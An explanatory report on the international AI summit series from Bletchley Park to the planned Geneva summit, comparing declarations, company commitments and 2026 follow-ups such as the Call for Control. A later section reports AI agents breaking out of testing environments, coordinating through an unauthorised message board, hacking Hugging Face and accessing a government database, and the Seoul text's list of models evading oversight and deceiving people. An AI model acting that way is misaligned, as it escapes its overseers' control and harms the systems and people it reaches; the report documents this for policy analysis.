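# International AI safety summits: what they have achieved, and whether safety and innovation are complementary

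## What are the AI safety summits?

The AI safety summits are a series of international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, technology companies, academics and civil society groups discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Only the first had "safety" in its official name.

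| Date | Host | Official name | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Managing the risks of the most advanced AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | "Towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Public interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global AI governance |
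| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | Seven pillars, among them human capital, access to AI resources, trustworthy AI and economic growth |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The Seoul theme comes from the title of the leaders' session in the UK Government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders held that session by video link, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the think tank CSIS, and ministers met the next day. The New Delhi event lasted five days, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026), and its declaration came out late on the Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The dates and theme for Geneva come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will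 host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

### Why Britain called the first summit

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction updated on the eve of the meeting, sets out the government's reasons for hosting it. The government said that models many times more powerful than the existing ones might soon appear, that even their developers had trouble predicting what they would be able to do, and that by default the models would be available to people who meant harm. Several bodies already worked on other problems with AI, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The government wanted the meeting to add to their work without repeating it, so it chose the newest and most powerful systems as the subject.

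A week before the summit, the government published a set of papers on those systems, drawing partly on intelligence assessments. In the UK Government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, argued that no country could deal with the risks alone. The announcement also previewed a speech in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would say he was going to address people's fears about AI so that they and their children could have the opportunities. Four of the summit's five official objectives concerned risk, research and cooperation. The fifth was to show that safe development would allow people around the world to use AI for good, so the idea that safety helps people benefit from AI was there from the start.

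### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it more fully as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, that could do comparable harm. As the technology advances, a promise about "frontier AI" comes to cover different systems without anyone rewriting it. A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in December 2026.

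Governments have named three broad kinds of risk from these models. One is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The UK Government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for Bletchley, divides misuse into dual-use science (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons), cyber risks, and disinformation and influence operations.

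Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it. This can happen even without a malicious user. The discussion paper describes two ways this could happen. People might gradually hand over more decisions to misaligned systems, whose aims differ from what their makers intended, or future systems might themselves act to reduce human control.

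Wider social harm is the loosest of the three categories. It includes bias and discrimination, misinformation and the mass automation of jobs, and it can arise when many people use AI for ordinary purposes. The British hosts thought existing national and international processes were best suited to handling these problems, but gave them some time on the agenda. Some guests disagreed with these priorities. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that social harms may themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

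The categories overlap, most clearly for disinformation. The discussion paper lists it under misuse, the introduction to the summit lists misinformation among the wider social risks, and the Bletchley Declaration calls disinformation a risk that frontier AI may "amplify".

### Why "safety" left the name

In their declaration, the governments at Bletchley Park referred to "future international AI Safety Summits", and the British summary gave that title to the coming meetings in South Korea and France, but neither host used it. South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* treated this wider scope as the main difference from Bletchley.

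France went further and renamed the summit. Its special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, gave two reasons in an interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). The first was that "safety, we also think, has a tendency to focus on the risks" and therefore discourages people from taking the initiative. The second was that, after two summits, the organisers wanted to show that they were not "just meeting to meet".

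France also had an economic interest in the change, because it wanted to attract investment and support Mistral AI, a French developer of frontier models. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence institute. American observers read the new name similarly. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* took "action" to mean the adoption of AI, and in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) the political theorist Rob Reich described a turn from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest. The programme still covered safety. "Trust in AI" was one of its five themes, and France announced its own AI safety institute a week before the meeting.

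India chose the word "impact" for its summit's name. Some policymakers at New Delhi told Nolan that the summit continued a move from governance to commerce that began in Paris. The Swiss have avoided any such word in the name of theirs. Katharina Frey, an adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told the Indian news site ThePrint that "Geneva AI Summit" suits the country's neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

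### What a summit produces, and whom it binds

Summits produce four main kinds of document, which are easy to confuse in news reports. The most prominent is the leaders' declaration, a joint text in which governments state what they believe and intend. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which has an annex on scientific cooperation. The Bletchley Declaration is the same kind of document, although its title refers to "countries attending" rather than leaders.

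Ministers may then agree their own statement, usually more detailed and sometimes backed by more countries. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

The host alone writes a chair's summary. The British government issued the Bletchley summary "in their capacity as Chair", which allowed it to include ideas that the participants had not agreed on. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Someone proposed that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The summary does not name the people who made these suggestions, and countries did not accept them by attending the meeting.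 A host can also issue a chair's statement on a particular session. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and companies, including Amazon Web Services and xAI, that backed a plan for testing new models.

Company commitments are promises that businesses make. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in May 2024. More companies joined later, and the UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists additions up to 7 February 2025.

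None of these documents is a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Many states must ratify a treaty at home before it takes effect for them. The governments at Bletchley Park knew the difference, since some of them were then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, and the British summary included a separate welcome for that work. For their own declaration they chose verbs such as "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", which express an intention without creating a legal duty.

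The clearest evidence that the summit declarations are not legally binding comes from the European Union, which has to classify a text before it can endorse it. Ahead of the Paris summit, its member states voted on the government declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement). The notice of the result, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), has the heading "Approval of an NBI", an abbreviation for non-binding instrument. A year later the Council used the full phrase in the title of its paper on the New Delhi text, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). A government can also endorse a summit text without joining the projects it describes. Italy voted for the Paris Statement but reserved the right to decide later whether to join a platform for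 public interest AI, because it had too few details about the platform.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026) is even more clearly voluntary. The section on each of its seven pillars uses the word "voluntary", and the governments mostly "take note of" the initiatives there. Joining is therefore easy. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations supported the text when it came out on 21 February 2026. By the second half of March, the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), gave a total of 91.

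A declaration or ministerial statement is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and other governments, journalists and voters can hold the governments that endorse it to their word. A chair's summary commits only the host, and only where the host announces plans of its own. The Seoul Commitments also rely on reputation, because the companies that signed them made "voluntary commitments", the term used in the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*. Such promises become enforceable only if a legislature, a regulator or a contract gives them legal force.

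### Frameworks, thresholds and institutes

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing the severe risks of its models and responding to them. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to publish one by the Paris summit.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories in Seoul agreed to state at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The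 UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that government ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, even if it now has a different name. Britain launched the first at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. Japan, South Korea and Canada followed around the time of the Seoul summit. Testing a model does not give an institute the power to block its release.

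### Safety, regulation and innovation

AI safety is different from AI regulation, though people often treat them as the same thing. The British hosts acknowledged in 2023 that AI safety had no universally agreed definition, and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". Safety in this sense is a property of a system or its use, while safety regulation is a set of legally binding rules on AI risk. A developer can make a model safer when no law requires it, and a badly designed law can cost developers money without making any model safer. People who oppose a rule also don't necessarily oppose safety. France tried to loosen the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, arguing that the draft could be fatal to Mistral and other European companies, as Neuillé recounted, and then set up a safety institute. Evidence that a particular law slows innovation therefore doesn't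 show that safety itself does.

This distinction matters for a claim that governments have made throughout the series. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders wrote that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals". This commits them to little, since goals that compete for the same money and engineers are also inter-related. In the annex, they went further and called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which is hard to dispute because few people would call unsafe innovation responsible. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications uses a stronger word for the Geneva summit's two priorities, seizing the opportunities of AI and ensuring its trustworthy use. It describes them as "complementary", which strictly means that more of one raises the value of having more of the other. Bouverot's remark about safety holding people back suggests the opposite.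 Whether safety speeds up AI innovation, slows it down or does some of each is an empirical question, and the leaders in Seoul offered no evidence on it.

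## What did governments agree at the four summits?

Governments agreed on five main texts: one at Bletchley Park, two in Seoul, one in Paris and one in New Delhi. None is legally binding. The texts differ in which dangers governments were willing to name, what they asked of AI developers, and whether they set themselves deadlines. The table compares the texts on these points, and on shared testing and access to AI. It treats the Seoul leaders' declaration and its annex on safety science as one text.

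| Text | Severe risks | Developers | Shared testing | Follow-up | Innovation and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | "Catastrophic" harm through misuse or loss of control; cybersecurity, biotechnology | "Particularly strong responsibility"; governments "encourage" openness | A research network; testing tools at national level | Another meeting in 2024 | "Pro-innovation" regulation; help for developing countries |
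| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent (21 May 2024) | No specific severe risk | "Particular responsibility"; governments "note" the Seoul Commitments | "Shared ambition" for a network; joint tests are a possible step | A gathering in France | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (22 May 2024) | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | "Particular responsibility"; governments "encourage" them to assess and reduce harm | Ministers "plan to" share test data and work on guidelines | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | "Committed" to easing access for small firms and researchers |
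| Paris Statement (February 2025) | Only "information integrity" | No duties; governments "note" earlier voluntary commitments | Nothing | A list of other events; no deadline | First priority is access; a platform for public interest AI |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | None | No duties; "industry-led voluntary measures" | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | No date | The main subject of the text |

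### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments used their strongest language about danger in the first summit's text, published by the UK Government. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered the matter urgent because nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

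Their promises were much milder. The firmest verb in the declaration is "resolve", which governments used four times, to say they would work together through existing forums, step up their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research, and keep a global dialogue going. A government could do all of this without passing a law or testing a model. On regulation, they wrote of building "respective risk-based policies", so each country would make its own, and added that approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. They also wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Governments could cite this text in support of either strict rules or hardly any.

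In a paragraph on developers of frontier AI, governments "affirm" that these companies have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring their systems are safe, including by testing them. This gives companies no specific duty that they could break. Governments also "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. This openness need only be "context-appropriate", and governments did not specify who decides what the context requires.

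The declaration mentions testing tools only as part of countries' domestic policies and contains no promise of joint testing. A smaller group of ten countries and the European Union backed a separate chair's statement from the UK Government, which contained the plan for governments and companies to work together on testing. The declaration's only date for future action is in its closing line, where governments look forward to "meeting again in 2024". They met six months later.

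### The Seoul texts

On 21 May 2024, leaders representing the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing plan met by video link and agreed a declaration. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, it mainly reiterated commitments from Bletchley. One addition was that countries' rules on AI should be interoperable, meaning compatible enough that a company working in several countries would not have to start from scratch in each.

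Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit were vaguer about danger than before, referring to a "broad range of risks" without mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They included one sentence on frontier developers, which recognises the companies' "particular responsibility" and "notes" the Seoul Commitments.

The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), sets out how AI safety institutes could cooperate. They could share information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitor harms and safety incidents, create tests and datasets together, and build shared technical resources. These would be reasonable tasks for an international testing body, but the leaders wrote only that their steps "may include" them. They called the network a "shared ambition" among "key partners", without naming the partners or setting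 a starting date. When they praised the existing institutes' work, they described its subject as "commercially and publicly available AI systems", which, read literally, excludes military systems and any model that a company keeps for its own use.

The ministers who met the next day at the AI Seoul Summit produced the most detailed of the five texts. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two ways in which a frontier model could pose a severe risk. It might meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit permission. Governments had written of "unintended issues of control" at Bletchley Park, and the ministers turned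 this into a list of behaviours that testers could look for.

They also came closer than anyone else in the series to accepting duties of their own. They recognised "our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models in their jurisdictions. They also recognised an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations, which are tests by someone other than the developer. They planned to share test datasets and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

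The governments also agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without adequate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was far short of agreeing on thresholds, but it was specific enough that anyone could check at the summit whether the proposals existed. Donelan, the British technology secretary, distinguished these thresholds from the ones in the Seoul Commitments. She said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would agree on where risk becomes severe.

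The British hosts described the ministers' agreement in firmer terms than the ministers had used. According to the UK Government's press release, countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". In the statement itself, which covers severe risks more fully than the other summit texts, the ministers "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment, including by working with developers. They called themselves "committed" four times, always on innovation and inclusion rather than safety. They were committed to easing access to AI resources for small companies, startups and universities, making more such resources available to researchers, promoting AI education, and supporting advances in AI that might help with problems such as climate change and global health.

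### The Paris Statement

In Paris, governments changed the order of topics. Their statement lists six main priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The first is to make AI more accessible and so narrow the gaps between people and countries that have digital technology and those that lack it. The second includes safety as one of seven qualities AI should have, along with being open, inclusive and ethical. The other four concern innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation.

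The only risk that governments explicitly promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of the information people receive. They were also concerned about other problems, including inequality, market concentration and AI's energy use. But they did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds on which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then, and they did not use the term "frontier AI". They wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments" companies had made in Seoul, but did not ask whether any company had kept them.

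The same paragraph opens with one of the strongest claims about safety in the whole series, that harnessing the benefits of AI "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". The rest consists of praise for the first two summits, the sentence about information integrity and a promise to continue work on transparency, with no programme of safety work.

On other subjects the Paris Statement was more concrete than the earlier texts. Its founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support existing projects and reduce fragmentation between them, with help in areas such as data, computing power, auditing and training. Participants discussed AI and energy at a summit for the first time and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need to learn more about how AI affects jobs, through a network of observatories. They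 reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations. The statement ends with a list of coming events, including a summit in Kigali, but it did not require anyone to complete any work before them.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The Bletchley Park text used "risk" more than a dozen times, and the Paris text used it once. Governments organised the New Delhi text around seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras, and attached at least one voluntary initiative to each.

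| Pillar | What governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying and expanding successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
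| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and methods |
| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |

Under six of the pillars, governments "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that it exists without approving or rejecting it. Under the remaining pillar, on security, they "recognize the development" of the Trusted AI Commons, wording that is hardly stronger.

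That pillar is the closest the declaration comes to the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm. Governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They did not explain what AI systems should be secure against. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a cautious tone on safety risks, from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but none of these three appears in the declaration. The Trusted AI Commons could help people test models, since anyone may use and adapt its tools and benchmarks (standard tests), but it does not commit any countries to testing the same model or comparing results.

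Negotiators had settled almost all of this wording before the delegates arrived in New Delhi for five days of discussion. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper of 10 February, contains a revised draft with the same seven pillars and voluntary initiatives. The draft differs from the final version only in minor points of spelling and grammar and in the list of endorsing countries, where it has just the letters A, B and C. In the closing text, governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to turning them into concrete actions, but they set no date for any.

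### Foundations, charters and investment pledges

Many outcomes of the Paris and New Delhi summits are not in the declarations, and news reports often mixed government decisions with company announcements.

Current AI, launched at the Paris summit, is a mixture of the two. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, described it as a foundation for creating "public goods" in AI, with money from France, technology companies and philanthropic groups. According to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the foundation would widen access to datasets in fields such as healthcare and education, pay for open-source tools, and develop ways to audit AI systems and measure their effects on society. Nine countries were partners, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, but France was the only government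 among the seven core partners, which included Google, Salesforce, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that this was a "really strong outcome" of the summit, because the new body already had a budget. But in July 2026, 17 months after the launch, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the organisation had "just started spending". France had contributed €100 million, and total commitments stood at a little over $400 million, about the same as at the launch, against a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

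The New Delhi initiative that dealt most directly with access was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. This governmental text is meant to promote access to the basic resources for AI, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen AI industries while respecting national laws. Taking note of the charter did not commit any country to provide others with computing power, data or money. IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, includes further documents that the declaration does not mention, on subjects including climate, child safety and AI governance.

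The Indian government also announced on its own that it would add 20,000 graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, to the more than 38,000 it already provided under a national programme, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). It also announced eight Indian foundation models, which are meant to cover all 22 of the country's recognised languages. It signed a separate declaration with the United States supporting an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as Dawn reported.

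Companies made their own promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced and leading developers endorsed. Nolan reported two. The first was to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that researchers and policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to improve the testing of AI in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quoted the second's aim as "to ensure effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", and reported that companies would have "flexibility" in how they do the evaluations. The ministers in Seoul had similarly written that safety testing should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, but the stated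 purpose in New Delhi was that AI should work well for more people.

The largest numbers came from investors, but reports of the summit vary from about $200 billion to more than $250 billion, partly because the figures measure different things. In the first days of the summit, the Indian government's Press Information Bureau reported a forecast by the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who was optimistic that more than $200 billion would "flow into India's AI ecosystem over the next two years". By 20 February he said that commitments had already passed $250 billion, according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. The same report put the pledges for AI infrastructure at more than $200 billion.

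The pledges are hard to reconcile with the two-year forecast. Nolan reported that Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, and its telecoms arm promised $110 billion over seven years, and that its rival Adani promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. If both companies spent at an even pace, a little over $50 billion of that $210 billion would come in the first two years. Some of the other large sums were not new, or not only for India. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030 across the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it had committed $17.5 billion of its spending in India the year before. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and General Catalyst committed $10 billion and $5 billion, according to the ministry's account in The Tribune. All of these figures are companies' announcements about their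 own money, and none appears in the declaration that governments endorsed.

### Did the series lose its safety content?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the New Delhi Declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told Dawn that its wide support, especially from the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, was a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda and that the text did not meaningfully protect the public. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it had reached the official outcome. He was right about the declaration, although India's list did include a separate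 document on child safety. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), an analysis from a research lab at the Atlantic Council, objected that the summit had produced guiding principles without any means of accountability or enforcement.

The complaints about voluntary promises and missing enforcement are fair, but they apply to every text in the series, including the one from Bletchley Park. The United States refused to sign the Paris Statement even though it contained no duties for developers, which also weakens Kak's inference from the American signature. The change in what governments wrote about is better evidence of decline. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, trace a shift from existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, to "secure and trusted AI". Governments at Bletchley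 Park wrote of catastrophic harm and never used the word "existential", but the texts clearly show a shift in that direction. In 2024 ministers agreed on a description of the model behaviour they feared and on a date for proposals, whereas in 2026 governments did not agree on any severe risk.

Others reply that the early summits took a narrow view of whose problems mattered. South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the growing number of high-level meetings on AI had helped to build a system of governance that left many of those countries' priorities at the margins. It presented the Indian summit as a demonstration of how to put their needs at the centre. After attending, Casovan (2026) wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that fewer than a fifth of the world's people identify as English speakers,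 yet most work on AI has been in English, and that people in the Global South face different conditions from those that have shaped the field. The New Delhi text's voluntary form may also have helped to widen support. NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration* described it as an attempt to bridge the differences between advanced AI economies and developing countries that want access to the technology. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Fiji and Mozambique endorsed the text, and none of them is among the original signatories of the earlier ones.

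Access is a reasonable first concern for a government whose schools and clinics cannot get AI that works in the local language, but addressing it did not require dropping severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all supported the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has passages on biological weapons and on models that deceive people, as well as firm promises on access and education. So the decline did not begin when South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Defenders of the New Delhi text could answer that about 90 countries had to agree on it, compared with 27 in Seoul, and that a longer list of signatories usually means less detail. That may be so, but the published texts don't show whether a sentence about severe risks would have stopped any country from signing.

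Countries that came seeking access to AI also got little from the declaration. Governments only took note of the charter on AI resources and, as Nolan pointed out, avoided the fact that a few economies and corporations hold the computing power, data and expertise needed to build frontier models. She estimated that the United States and China have roughly 90% of AI computing infrastructure.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical than Kak. He told Dawn that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and told Nolan that he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Critics and defenders of the summit both looked to the United Nations for the next step. DFRLab wanted the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel to turn the principles into shared safety standards with measurable indicators. The South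 Centre wanted the same two bodies to coordinate the summits with the many other AI initiatives, so that governance would support development in the Global South.

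## What has been agreed on frontier AI outside the summit series?

In 2026 governments discussed frontier AI at the G7, the United Nations and a meeting in Paris, and the United States and China began separate talks. Two texts came out of this. In the Call for Control (21 September), national leaders made three demands of companies, governments and the members of the United Nations. In the Paris Call (9 November), governments and AI companies made promises together. Both texts deal with severe risks that the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration left out, but neither is a treaty or has a deadline.

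### Why the subject moved

The summit calendar is part of the reason. Governments named no severe risk at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the next summit was not due until June 2027. In the meantime, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got into computers they had no permission to use. The UN's scientific panel on AI described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and, in July, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts this case and a second, disclosed by Australia's prime minister on 23 September, in which an OpenAI agent accessed a government database of health statistics.

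The Call for Control gave such incidents as a reason to act. It said that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development.

At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The count measures attention to AI in general rather than to severe risks. According to the UN, many speakers were concerned with accountability and fair access as well as control.

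### Evian, Geneva and the Security Council

The G7 held a meeting on AI in Evian, France. The Paris Call later listed it among the efforts that had prepared the way for "concrete cooperation", but mentioned no decision from it.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July. It gives all UN members a place to discuss AI governance, which the G7 cannot do, but it has no power to make rules. The UN's older AI for Good summit took place in the city at the same time and drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). On frontier risk, the UN's scientific panel was more visible than the Dialogue because its account of the Hugging Face attack appeared just as the General Assembly opened.

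On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened the meeting. It justified bringing AI to the Council, which deals with threats to international peace, by arguing that AI makes dual-use knowledge easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields.

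Four outside speakers made proposals, which the Chinese state news agency reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
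- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and global standards for testing models.
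- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He was more worried than the others about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI, and wanted more use of open-source tools.

All four wanted companies or governments to share more information about incidents, a modest request compared with a ban or an inspection system. Delangue's company had recently been attacked.

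The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation described China's position as the opposite. The meeting was a briefing, where the Council hears speakers and members give their views, so it put loss of control on the Council's agenda but created no new obligations.

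### The Call for Control

The leaders of Norway and Finland had launched their appeal two days earlier. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text with the names of leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, and says that others could still join. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that France was not among the 20 countries.

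The first demand is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should have enough access to a model to assess its risks. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, accurately summarised the text as a call for mandatory testing but left out that the leaders were addressing companies. A company can make testing mandatory for its own staff through its safety framework, but only a legislature or regulator can make it mandatory for every company, and the leaders did not explicitly ask for a law.

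A requirement to test models before deployment would also come too late for some of the incidents that worried them if it applied only at release. OpenAI's agents escaped while they were still in testing environments.

In the second demand, the leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Governments in New Delhi had discussed access mainly as a way to build and use AI. In this demand, access also means being able to find out whether a model is dangerous, which matters to a country that imports all its frontier AI.

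The third demand, the most ambitious, is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification would mean checking that countries and companies do what they have promised. Convening states at thresholds would continue the work on risk thresholds that ministers began in Seoul but did not finish. The leaders did not propose any thresholds or say who would decide that a model had crossed one. They also asked UN members only to "explore" the institution, so members could meet the demand by discussing it and deciding not to create it.

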